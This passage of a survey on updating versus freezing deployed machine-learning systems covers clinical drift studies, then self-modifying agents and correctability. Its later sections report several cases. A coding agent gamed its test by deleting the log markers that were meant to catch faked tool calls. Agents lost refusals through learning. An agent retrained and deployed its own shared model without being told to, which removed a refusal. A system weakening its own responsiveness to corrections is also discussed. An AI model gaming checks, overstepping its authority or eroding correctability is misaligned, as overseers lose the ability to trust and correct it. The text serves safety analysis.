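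These studies rely on simulations and laboratory experiments, so how often losses accumulate in real products is much less clear. Renggli and colleagues examined one real sequence, eight versions of an emotion classifier that its developers had entered in a competition. Results on the development data favoured the eighth version, but on the 5,509 competition test cases the researchers' system would have kept the seventh. This is an example of a false improvement, and eight versions are too few to reveal a slow decline.

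The best-documented product cases also do not show whether small accepted updates add up to a large loss. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was a single large change, and the published Fibresolve comparison covers only one update. Cursor releases new versions of Composer often enough for losses to build up, but its published results for Composer 1.5 do not cover a series of versions.

A company that has kept its old versions could check whether small losses have added up by running all the versions on one new test set that had not influenced any of them. A steady decline from version to version would be evidence of creep, while a sudden drop would point to a single bad update that had passed its test.

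## Whether freezing a system keeps it safe

One advantage of locking a model, as some regulators require, is that a series of updates cannot make it less safe. But assessors tested the locked version under particular conditions. If those conditions change, the model may no longer behave as it did in the assessment, even though its weights are the same.

Let R_t(w) be the error rate of version w at time t. If assessors tested version w₀ at time 0 and version w_t is in service now, the error rate has changed by

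R_t(w_t) − R_0(w₀) = [R_t(w₀) − R_0(w₀)] + [R_t(w_t) − R_t(w₀)]

The first bracket is the drift effect, which is how changing conditions affect the assessed version. The second is the update effect, which is negative if the updates helped. Freezing sets the update effect to zero but does not reduce the drift effect. Testing whether freezing was the right choice requires running the frozen and updated versions on the same recent cases. Many studies of ageing models have no updated version, so they measure only the drift effect.

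### Risk scores that went out of date

Doctors have seen large drift effects in simple risk formulas. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how Davis and colleagues built models of hospital-acquired kidney injury from US veterans' records for 2003 and tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. The models kept ranking patients about equally well, but their calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual rates, got worse. Kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% of patients, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk.

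EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, drifted further from the actual death rates. Among 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% for those in 2001, when the actual rate was 4.1%. For those in 2011, it predicted 7.6%, when the actual rate was 2.8%. A hospital with typical patients and a 5% death rate would have appeared to do better than expected in 2011, although its patients were dying at nearly twice the average rate.

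More recent AI systems show the same pattern. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while their models and decision thresholds stayed the same. In the table, AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and a calibration slope of 1 is ideal.

| System | AUC before release | AUC after six months in use | Slope before release | Slope after six months in use |
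|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcomes from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

A slope below 1 means that the model exaggerates the differences in risk between patients. If it predicts risks of 10% and 50% for two patients, the second patient's predicted odds are nine times the first's. With a slope of 0.71, the real ratio is 9^0.71, or about 4.8.

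Loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. If a laboratory feed has started to arrive late, the hospital may therefore do better to repair the feed than to retrain the model on incomplete records. Kopanitsa excluded systems that had been retrained, so the study is good evidence that frozen models decay but doesn't show whether updates would have helped.

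### Frozen and updated versions on the same cases

The clearest comparison comes from Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used records of 409,307 emergency visits to replay five years of predictions about which children would need a bed. It compared the sum of each day's predicted probabilities with the number of children admitted, which averaged about 38 a day.

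| Retraining | Average daily error, in beds | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 | 0.843 |
| Monthly | 2.73 | 0.844 |
| Every three months | 3.69 | 0.842 |
| Every six months | 3.53 | 0.840 |
| Yearly | 4.08 | 0.837 |
| Every three years | 5.86 | 0.843 |
| Never | 7.69 | 0.822 |

The frozen model's error rose from 2.7 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, a drift effect of 7.9 beds. The error of the model retrained weekly was 1.8 beds in 2024, so the update effect was −8.8 beds, which slightly more than cancelled the drift. Monthly retraining was statistically no worse than weekly. The frozen model mostly predicted too few admissions, which would leave a hospital short of beds.

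The group repeated the exercise at a Perth hospital that treats both adults and children. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on visits from 2016 and 2017 had an average error of 7.42 beds a day over the next six years. Retraining cut this to 4.48 beds when done quarterly and 4.02 when done half-yearly, and the researchers found no real difference between the two schedules. Each retraining used all the earlier data, so some of the gain may come from having more training data as well as more recent data. The bed error grew over the six years in all three versions, including the two that were retrained.

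Both studies replayed old records, so no prediction influenced anyone's care. That makes the comparison clean, but it leaves out a difficulty for models in service, whose predictions can change the care patients receive.

Malware detection is a comparison closer to safety because a missed file can do damage. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports an experiment in which a detector was trained on three months of files, frozen, and tested on each later month. Its threshold was meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files, but it flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Its AUC never fell below 0.9986, so monitoring AUC alone would not have revealed the problem. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total. In the last two months, the frozen detector missed 3.8% of malware, while one retrained every month missed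 0.5%.

*Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) tested retraining schedules on about 1,200 batches of a chemical that Merck made over five years. During that time, a supplier moved its production to another site. Retraining after every five batches, or roughly every ten days, worked best under both sudden and gradual change. Searching for new model settings at each retraining took more computing without improving the predictions. The schedules tested included no retraining at all, so the study bears on freezing, although the harm at stake is only a spoiled batch.

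Freezing a system does little harm where conditions hold steady. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* reports on models trained with data from 2017 to 2021. On patients from 2023, the original models did about as well as versions retrained from scratch or updated with the 2022 data. Resistance rates had barely changed, so the newer data added little information.

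*Black-Mamba* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasting. Two adaptive versions of a model performed almost the same as the frozen one on most real data sets, and only two of those sets, exchange rates and traffic, contained substantial concept drift. Both adaptive versions performed much better than the frozen one on artificial data in which the researchers changed the underlying rule.

### When an update makes things worse

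An update can also make a system less safe while improving the metric its developer tracks. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes software that monitors a robot and raises an alarm when it predicts that a task will fail. In one set of simulated tasks, adjusting the alarm threshold after every attempt cut false alarms to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29.4% of failures. When the threshold was adjusted using only successful attempts, false alarms were 8.2% and the monitor flagged 94.1% of failures. The likely reason is that including failed attempts shifts the threshold so that signs of failure count as normal.

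With the better rule, updating the monitor worked better than freezing it. On another set of tasks, the updated monitor warned early of 48% of failures, compared with 39% for the frozen one, and raised fewer early false alarms. If the comparison had included only the bad rule, freezing would have looked convincingly better.

More updating can also make performance worse. At the children's hospital, retraining every three months gave a slightly larger average error than retraining every six. In their bio-creep research, Feng and colleagues simulated conditions so unstable that even their strictest approval rule gave lower average sensitivity than keeping the original model.

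*Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises a later study by Davis and colleagues on predicting kidney injury after a heart procedure. They compared leaving the original model unchanged, retraining it every year, and updating it only when monitoring showed a need. Over six years, the monitored model was retrained once and recalibrated twice, and it had the best calibration.

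Recalibration is a much smaller change than retraining. It keeps the model and corrects its output with two numbers:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

As long as b is positive, the ranking of patients stays the same. This suits models such as EuroSCORE, whose ranking held up while its predicted risks drifted. For a patient with the average predicted risk in 2011, 7.6%, setting b to 1 and a to −1.05 would lower the prediction to 2.8%. Recalibration is a bounded form of adaptation because it changes only two numbers, which assessors can examine far more easily than a new model, and it addresses the most common fault in frozen risk scores. It would help the scan-based system less, because that system's ranking also got worse.

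### Learning from outcomes that the model changed

Retraining and recalibration rely on recorded outcomes, and a model in use can change those outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors treat the patients it flags, and some of those patients never develop shock. The records then make the model look as if it had overestimated the risk.

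Suppose the model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of shock if they receive no early treatment. Doctors treat everyone whose risk is above 30%, the treatment prevents half the cases, and 20 patients develop shock. A developer who retrains on these records without accounting for treatment gets a model that fits the data better than the old one but gives similar patients a risk of 20%. Doctors therefore no longer treat them early, and 40 of the next 100 develop shock, up from 20.

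The frozen model would have been safer here, even though its predictions would have been off by a factor of two on a standard calibration test. This also makes the evidence from deployed systems harder to interpret. Two of the four systems that Kopanitsa followed were meant to prompt earlier care, so part of their apparent decline could have come from patients whom doctors had helped. Kopanitsa acknowledges that outcomes influenced by a model are hard to use as independent evidence about it.

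Feedback can also confirm a bad prediction. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model gives transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. After retraining, the model puts their chance of survival at 0%. Freezing the model would keep the estimate at 9%, so these patients would still be excluded even if the treatment improved.

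Developers can reduce the problem by training a model to predict what would happen under a specified treatment. This requires good records of which treatment each patient received, and assumptions about why doctors chose it. Hospitals can also randomly assign some units to work without the model, which provides outcomes it has not influenced. Such trials can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the model may be out of date by the time the trial ends.

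Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable mitigation measures. The article does not prohibit learning in service, and it sets no numerical test for when a provider has done enough.

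The wording of this duty better fits a system that updates itself than one that stays locked between releases. If a manufacturer retrained the septic shock model on hospital records once a year, the same loop would run from one release to the next, but it is less clear that the duty would apply. The question is not yet pressing for medical devices because the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements.

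### Average performance and safety

Most of these comparisons measure average error, which can fall while the more dangerous kind of error becomes more common. At the second Perth hospital, retraining every six months raised accuracy from 83.0% to 85.9%. Specificity rose from 90.8% to 95.4%, but sensitivity fell from 65.6% to 64.5%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 300 needed admission, the retrained model would wrongly predict about 32 admissions instead of 64, but miss about 107 needed admissions instead of 103.

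The loss of sensitivity is small and could be due to chance, and it hardly matters for planning beds, which depends only on the daily total. If the same model were used to decide who saw a doctor first, four more missed patients could matter more than 32 fewer false alarms. The developer would then need a separate limit on missed cases, because accuracy can rise even when the model misses more patients.

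The case for updating is strongest where outcomes arrive quickly, are easy to verify and do not depend on the prediction. Bed forecasting, malware detection and chemical production nearly meet these conditions, and in all three the frozen model did worse on the same data. Freezing has a stronger case when conditions are stable, as with antibiotic resistance, or when the system would learn from a misleading signal, such as users' approval or the outcomes of patients whom doctors treated because of its predictions. The choice is hardest for clinical warning systems, because a frozen model can become less accurate while its own predictions affect the records needed to update it.

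For language-model agents, the evidence on refusals mostly favours freezing. Several agents refused fewer harmful requests after harmless experience, while the versions that had not learned kept refusing as before. But those experiments gave both versions the same fixed tests, and none followed a frozen agent through years of new requests. The malware results suggest that this gap matters, because attackers kept producing malware families the detector had never seen. People who want a harmful answer can likewise look for new ways to ask, and a frozen agent would stay vulnerable to any that worked until its developer released a new version or added an outside filter.

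## Whether guarantees hold when a system can change how it learns

An agent that could write and release its own new versions could fix a weakness without waiting for its developer. But the guarantees that make automatic updates tolerable depend on parts of the system that the agent must not change. For example, a Seldonian safety test limits how often a learning procedure releases an unsafe model, but only while the test's rules and data remain as the assessors set them.

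Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own weights, instructions, tools or learning procedure. An agent that saves a new tool is modifying itself, but people still decide how it learns. The harder case is a system that can also change how it searches for updates, the tests an update must pass or the passing score.

Suppose CodeBot may fail in at most 2% of cases, and a new version fails 400 of 10,000 test cases. Of those failures, 350 are among the 1,000 cases that involve one old programming language. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 5.2% on the failure rate, so the version fails the test. If CodeBot can edit the test set, it might drop the old language because few users still ask about it. The same version then fails 50 of 9,000 cases and passes, with an upper bound of about 1.8%. Dropping the language may be sensible, but the result no longer covers the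 requests that assessors had in mind. If CodeBot chose what to drop after seeing the failures, the bound is not valid for the remaining requests either.

### The Gödel machine

One way to keep a guarantee is to let a system change any part of itself, but only after it proves that the change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that works this way.

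The program starts with one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function u, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove that

u(rewrite now) > u(continue unchanged)

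When it finds a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The guarantee still holds because both sides of the inequality account for later rewrites. Continuing unchanged means continuing to search, so the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. Utility includes the effects of all later rewrites, so the machine cannot accept a change that would make it worse off by impairing its future judgement. It can even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

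Some of these proofs are easy. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of a subroutine, which is clearly worth the short time needed to install the change. Others are impossible, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine has to ignore any change it cannot prove to be an improvement, even if it is one.

A proof may also exist but take too long to find. The initial searcher tries short programs for generating proofs before long ones, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If there are ten possible instructions and the right program is twenty instructions long, the search could take up to 10^20 times as long as running that program alone. A computer doing a billion steps a second needs about 3,000 years for 10^20 steps. The machine can speed up its own search only after it finds a proof that the faster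 search is better.

Nobody knows how to write suitable axioms for an agent built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help, or it might confuse the agent if it was designed for a different set-up. The result depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and no one can derive it from the code.

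Even a complete proof would show only that a change was beneficial according to the utility function. If that function omitted privacy, the machine could correctly prove that leaking personal data was beneficial. Schmidhuber also describes environments where repeating one simple action forever earns the highest reward. There the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, after validly proving that this was an improvement.

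### Replacing proof with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead of proving that it helps. It starts with one coding agent, made of ordinary code around a frozen language model, and keeps an archive of every working agent it produces. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The parent reads its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code to make a new agent. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Zhang and colleagues keep weaker agents because they sometimes lead to better ones.

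The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 problems used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all problems | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
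| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The gains are real, since they mostly carry over to other models and to problems not used in the search. The Polyglot results also show the danger of reusing a test set. The winning agent scored 38.0% on the problems used to choose it but 30.7% on the full set, so a developer who looked only at the search results would have overestimated the improvement.

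Neither benchmark measures safety behaviours. One change the system discovered was to attempt a problem several times and have a model select the best answer. AFlow arrived at a similar workflow and lost most of its refusals. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out safety, self-modification could make misbehaviour worse from one generation to the next. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no harmful or malicious behaviour.

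The Darwin Gödel Machine can change only part of how it learns. It improves the code it uses to edit itself, but it cannot change the language model's weights, the benchmark, or the rules for which agents to keep and which to use as parents. Zhang and colleagues fixed those rules to save computing power, and suggest letting the system edit them in future.

### How one agent gamed its test

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests and that they had all passed, although it had run nothing. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

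Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, such as removing invented tool results from the text. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications. It removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector found nothing even though the agent had not fixed the fault.

The researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when agents could see the program. But hiding it was not enough, because it relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. A developer therefore has to protect the evidence a test uses as well as the test itself. For example, the service that runs the tools could keep its own record of each call in a place the agent cannot write to.

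The archive preserved every version and code change, which made the cheating easy to trace. Someone still had to read those changes, because this agent looked best by score alone.

### Systems that change more of the procedure

Newer systems have fewer fixed parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two relatives of the Darwin Gödel Machine, Gödel Agent (2025) and Hyperagents (2026), can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which is guided by the results of all of an agent's descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it is working. In these systems, a faulty change can affect how later changes are made.

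doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that inspects a neural network during training and diagnoses what the network is failing to learn. The agent can change the network's data, objective, update rule or architecture, using tools it builds itself. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) has models edit their own weights directly, and also tests them on a damaged copy of themselves.

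An assessor who had approved one of these learning procedures would have to check which parts were still in use. A safety test that the system could not change would still be valid. But a system that had changed its own objective might start producing many more unsafe versions, and its earlier record would no longer be a good guide.

### Whether the system stays correctable

A system that can change how it learns might make itself harder to correct. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that assessors should check for this as well as for good behaviour. They call a system "teachable" if it can still absorb corrections and new rules after any sequence of self-modifications that its controls allow.

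They describe a learner that responds both to task reward and to human corrections. In simplified form:

change in the model = a × (effect of task reward) + b × (effect of corrections)

Suppose the system can edit a and b, and each edit halves b. After ten edits, corrections have about a thousandth of their original effect. The developer can still send corrections, the update program still runs, and the system gets better at its tasks. Tests of its current behaviour might miss the problem, leaving it unnoticed until someone tried to change that behaviour.

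Corrections often stop a system from doing something that earned reward, so a system that keeps whichever edits raise its reward may keep those that weaken corrections, even without any hostility. Ordinary neural networks can also lose their ability to learn after long training, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Wang and colleagues think this problem could be worse in self-modifying systems because they could select the changes that cause it and then build on them.

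The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier and compared a version that stopped at a set limit with one that trained for longer. Ordinary accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. They then gave both versions the same corrections. Accuracy on new cases rose by 0.50 percentage points in the version that had stopped and 0.44 in the other, but the reported uncertainty on each figure was 0.3 to 0.4 points, much larger than the difference between them. The experiment varied only the amount of training, and neither version edited its own learning procedure. Wang and colleagues present it as an illustration and do not claim that it validates the theory for deployed systems.

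Their proposed test is still useful, and a developer could run it today. Each month, CodeBot's developer could train a disposable copy on 200 examples of a new rule, such as not suggesting a library that has a newly discovered flaw. Suppose this training reduces use of the library from 40% of suitable requests to 5% in January's copy, but only to 25% in June's. June's version would be harder to correct than January's, even if it passed every other safety test.

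Wang and colleagues propose that a system reject any self-modification that lowers its correctability below a set level, even if the change makes it more useful. They accept that this may reduce performance, and compare this trade-off to keeping a safe braking distance. They also insist that the system must not be able to rewrite the check, a requirement supported by the example of the agent that removed its own markers.

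A system that learns quickly from its developer might learn just as quickly from an attacker, so the developer would need a protected channel for corrections. Wang and colleagues describe a point beyond which more feedback may not help. Backups make this less final than they suggest, because a developer could restore a version from before that point, provided that the system had no access to the backups and someone noticed the problem in time.

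### What impossibility results rule out

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether an algorithm could determine in advance if a safety property will still hold after a system next changes itself. The starting point is Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can always determine whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

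A step of self-modification turns one program into another. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the step changes its safety status. One condition is that the step makes at least one safe program unsafe. If the effect of the step depends only on the program's behaviour, then whether its safety status changes also depends only on that behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies.

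Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even when assessors know that the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. The proof does not establish this for every modification that meets the theorem's conditions. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it answers every possible input, and the modification removes its answers to all inputs but one. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an assessor who knows that the current version is safe can be certain that the next one will be unsafe. The conclusion does hold for some other modifications.

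The paper also shows how a system can drift while passing every test. A system might answer the first 100 test questions correctly and all questions beyond those wrongly. When the developer adds question 101, the next version answers it correctly but still gets everything after it wrong. This can continue forever, with each version passing the whole test and failing on the next question. Someone who looks only at the test results cannot distinguish this system from one that is always right.

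Gumbau Mezquita does not claim that this is likely to happen by accident. The result depends on the test questions following a known order, which lets the system be right on exactly those questions. It is therefore a good reason to hide test questions from a system that can modify itself, but a much weaker objection to testing with random questions that the system cannot predict.

The theorem still applies when the supervisor is another AI system. A supervisor that can analyse everything a general system might do has to be just as general, and if it also modifies itself, someone has to check it too. A weaker supervisor avoids that difficulty but will miss some failures.

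### What restrictions can still achieve

These worst-case results show that no method works for every possible program, but an assessor needs a method that works for one particular system. Gumbau Mezquita states that the results do not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that the theorem on self-modification may not apply if a system can make only a small, fixed set of changes.

Suppose CodeBot can change only five of its settings, each with four possible values. That gives 4^5 = 1,024 possible versions, and testing each one 3,000 times would take about three million trials. A developer could finish those trials before release, but if CodeBot could write its own code, the number of versions would be practically unlimited.

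The theorem also does not rule out a gate that rejects any change it cannot verify, as a Seldonian test does, or fixed limits outside the system, such as the payment system's cap on refunds.

Schmidhuber argued in 2003 that Rice's theorem matters little in practice, because it concerns infinitely many possible inputs and a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. Gumbau Mezquita replies that checking one fixed, finite system may still take far too long, and that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite systems. Both points are correct. Schmidhuber's argument is useful to a developer with a narrow system, but Gumbau Mezquita's objections apply to anyone who wants a single certificate for everything a general system might become.

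### An agent that retrained its own model

A restriction on self-modification has to cover everything the system can reach. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) reports experiments in which a coding agent changed its own model although nobody had told it to train anything. The agent ran on an open-weights model, which is one whose weights anyone can download. The same model also powered an application that the agent maintained, which translated ordinary requests into an invented query language.

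The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the system. The agent identified the shared model as the cause, retrained it and deployed the new version. The application and all future copies of the agent then ran on the new model.

Agents were more likely to propose retraining if they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely if there was an obvious way to fix the application itself. The agent's ability also mattered. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The agents had good reason to try, because the application started with a score of 0% in a language the researchers had made up. The results therefore show that an ordinary request can lead to self-modification, but not how often this happens in real companies.

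Retraining also had effects beyond the repair. Irregular showed that a model updated this way could absorb sensitive information and later repeat it without access to the source. In another demonstration, the update removed a refusal the model had previously learned. Each change affected every service and agent that used the shared model, including those unrelated to the original fault.

Whether a model is locked in practice also depends on who has permission to replace it, and in this set-up the agent had that permission. A company with this set-up could still easily believe its model was locked, since it had no plan to let the model learn.

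Irregular therefore argues for authorising model changes separately from ordinary maintenance. Training a model and deploying software can each be a normal part of an engineer's job, but together they let an agent make lasting changes that nobody specifically approved. Irregular wants controls on whether an agent may change the model at all, and on how someone evaluates and approves the result. A company could let the agent propose a new model but let only a person or a separate system deploy it. Before approving the model, the company would need to test every service that shares it, because testing only the repaired application could miss that the model no longer refuses requests it used to refuse in another service.
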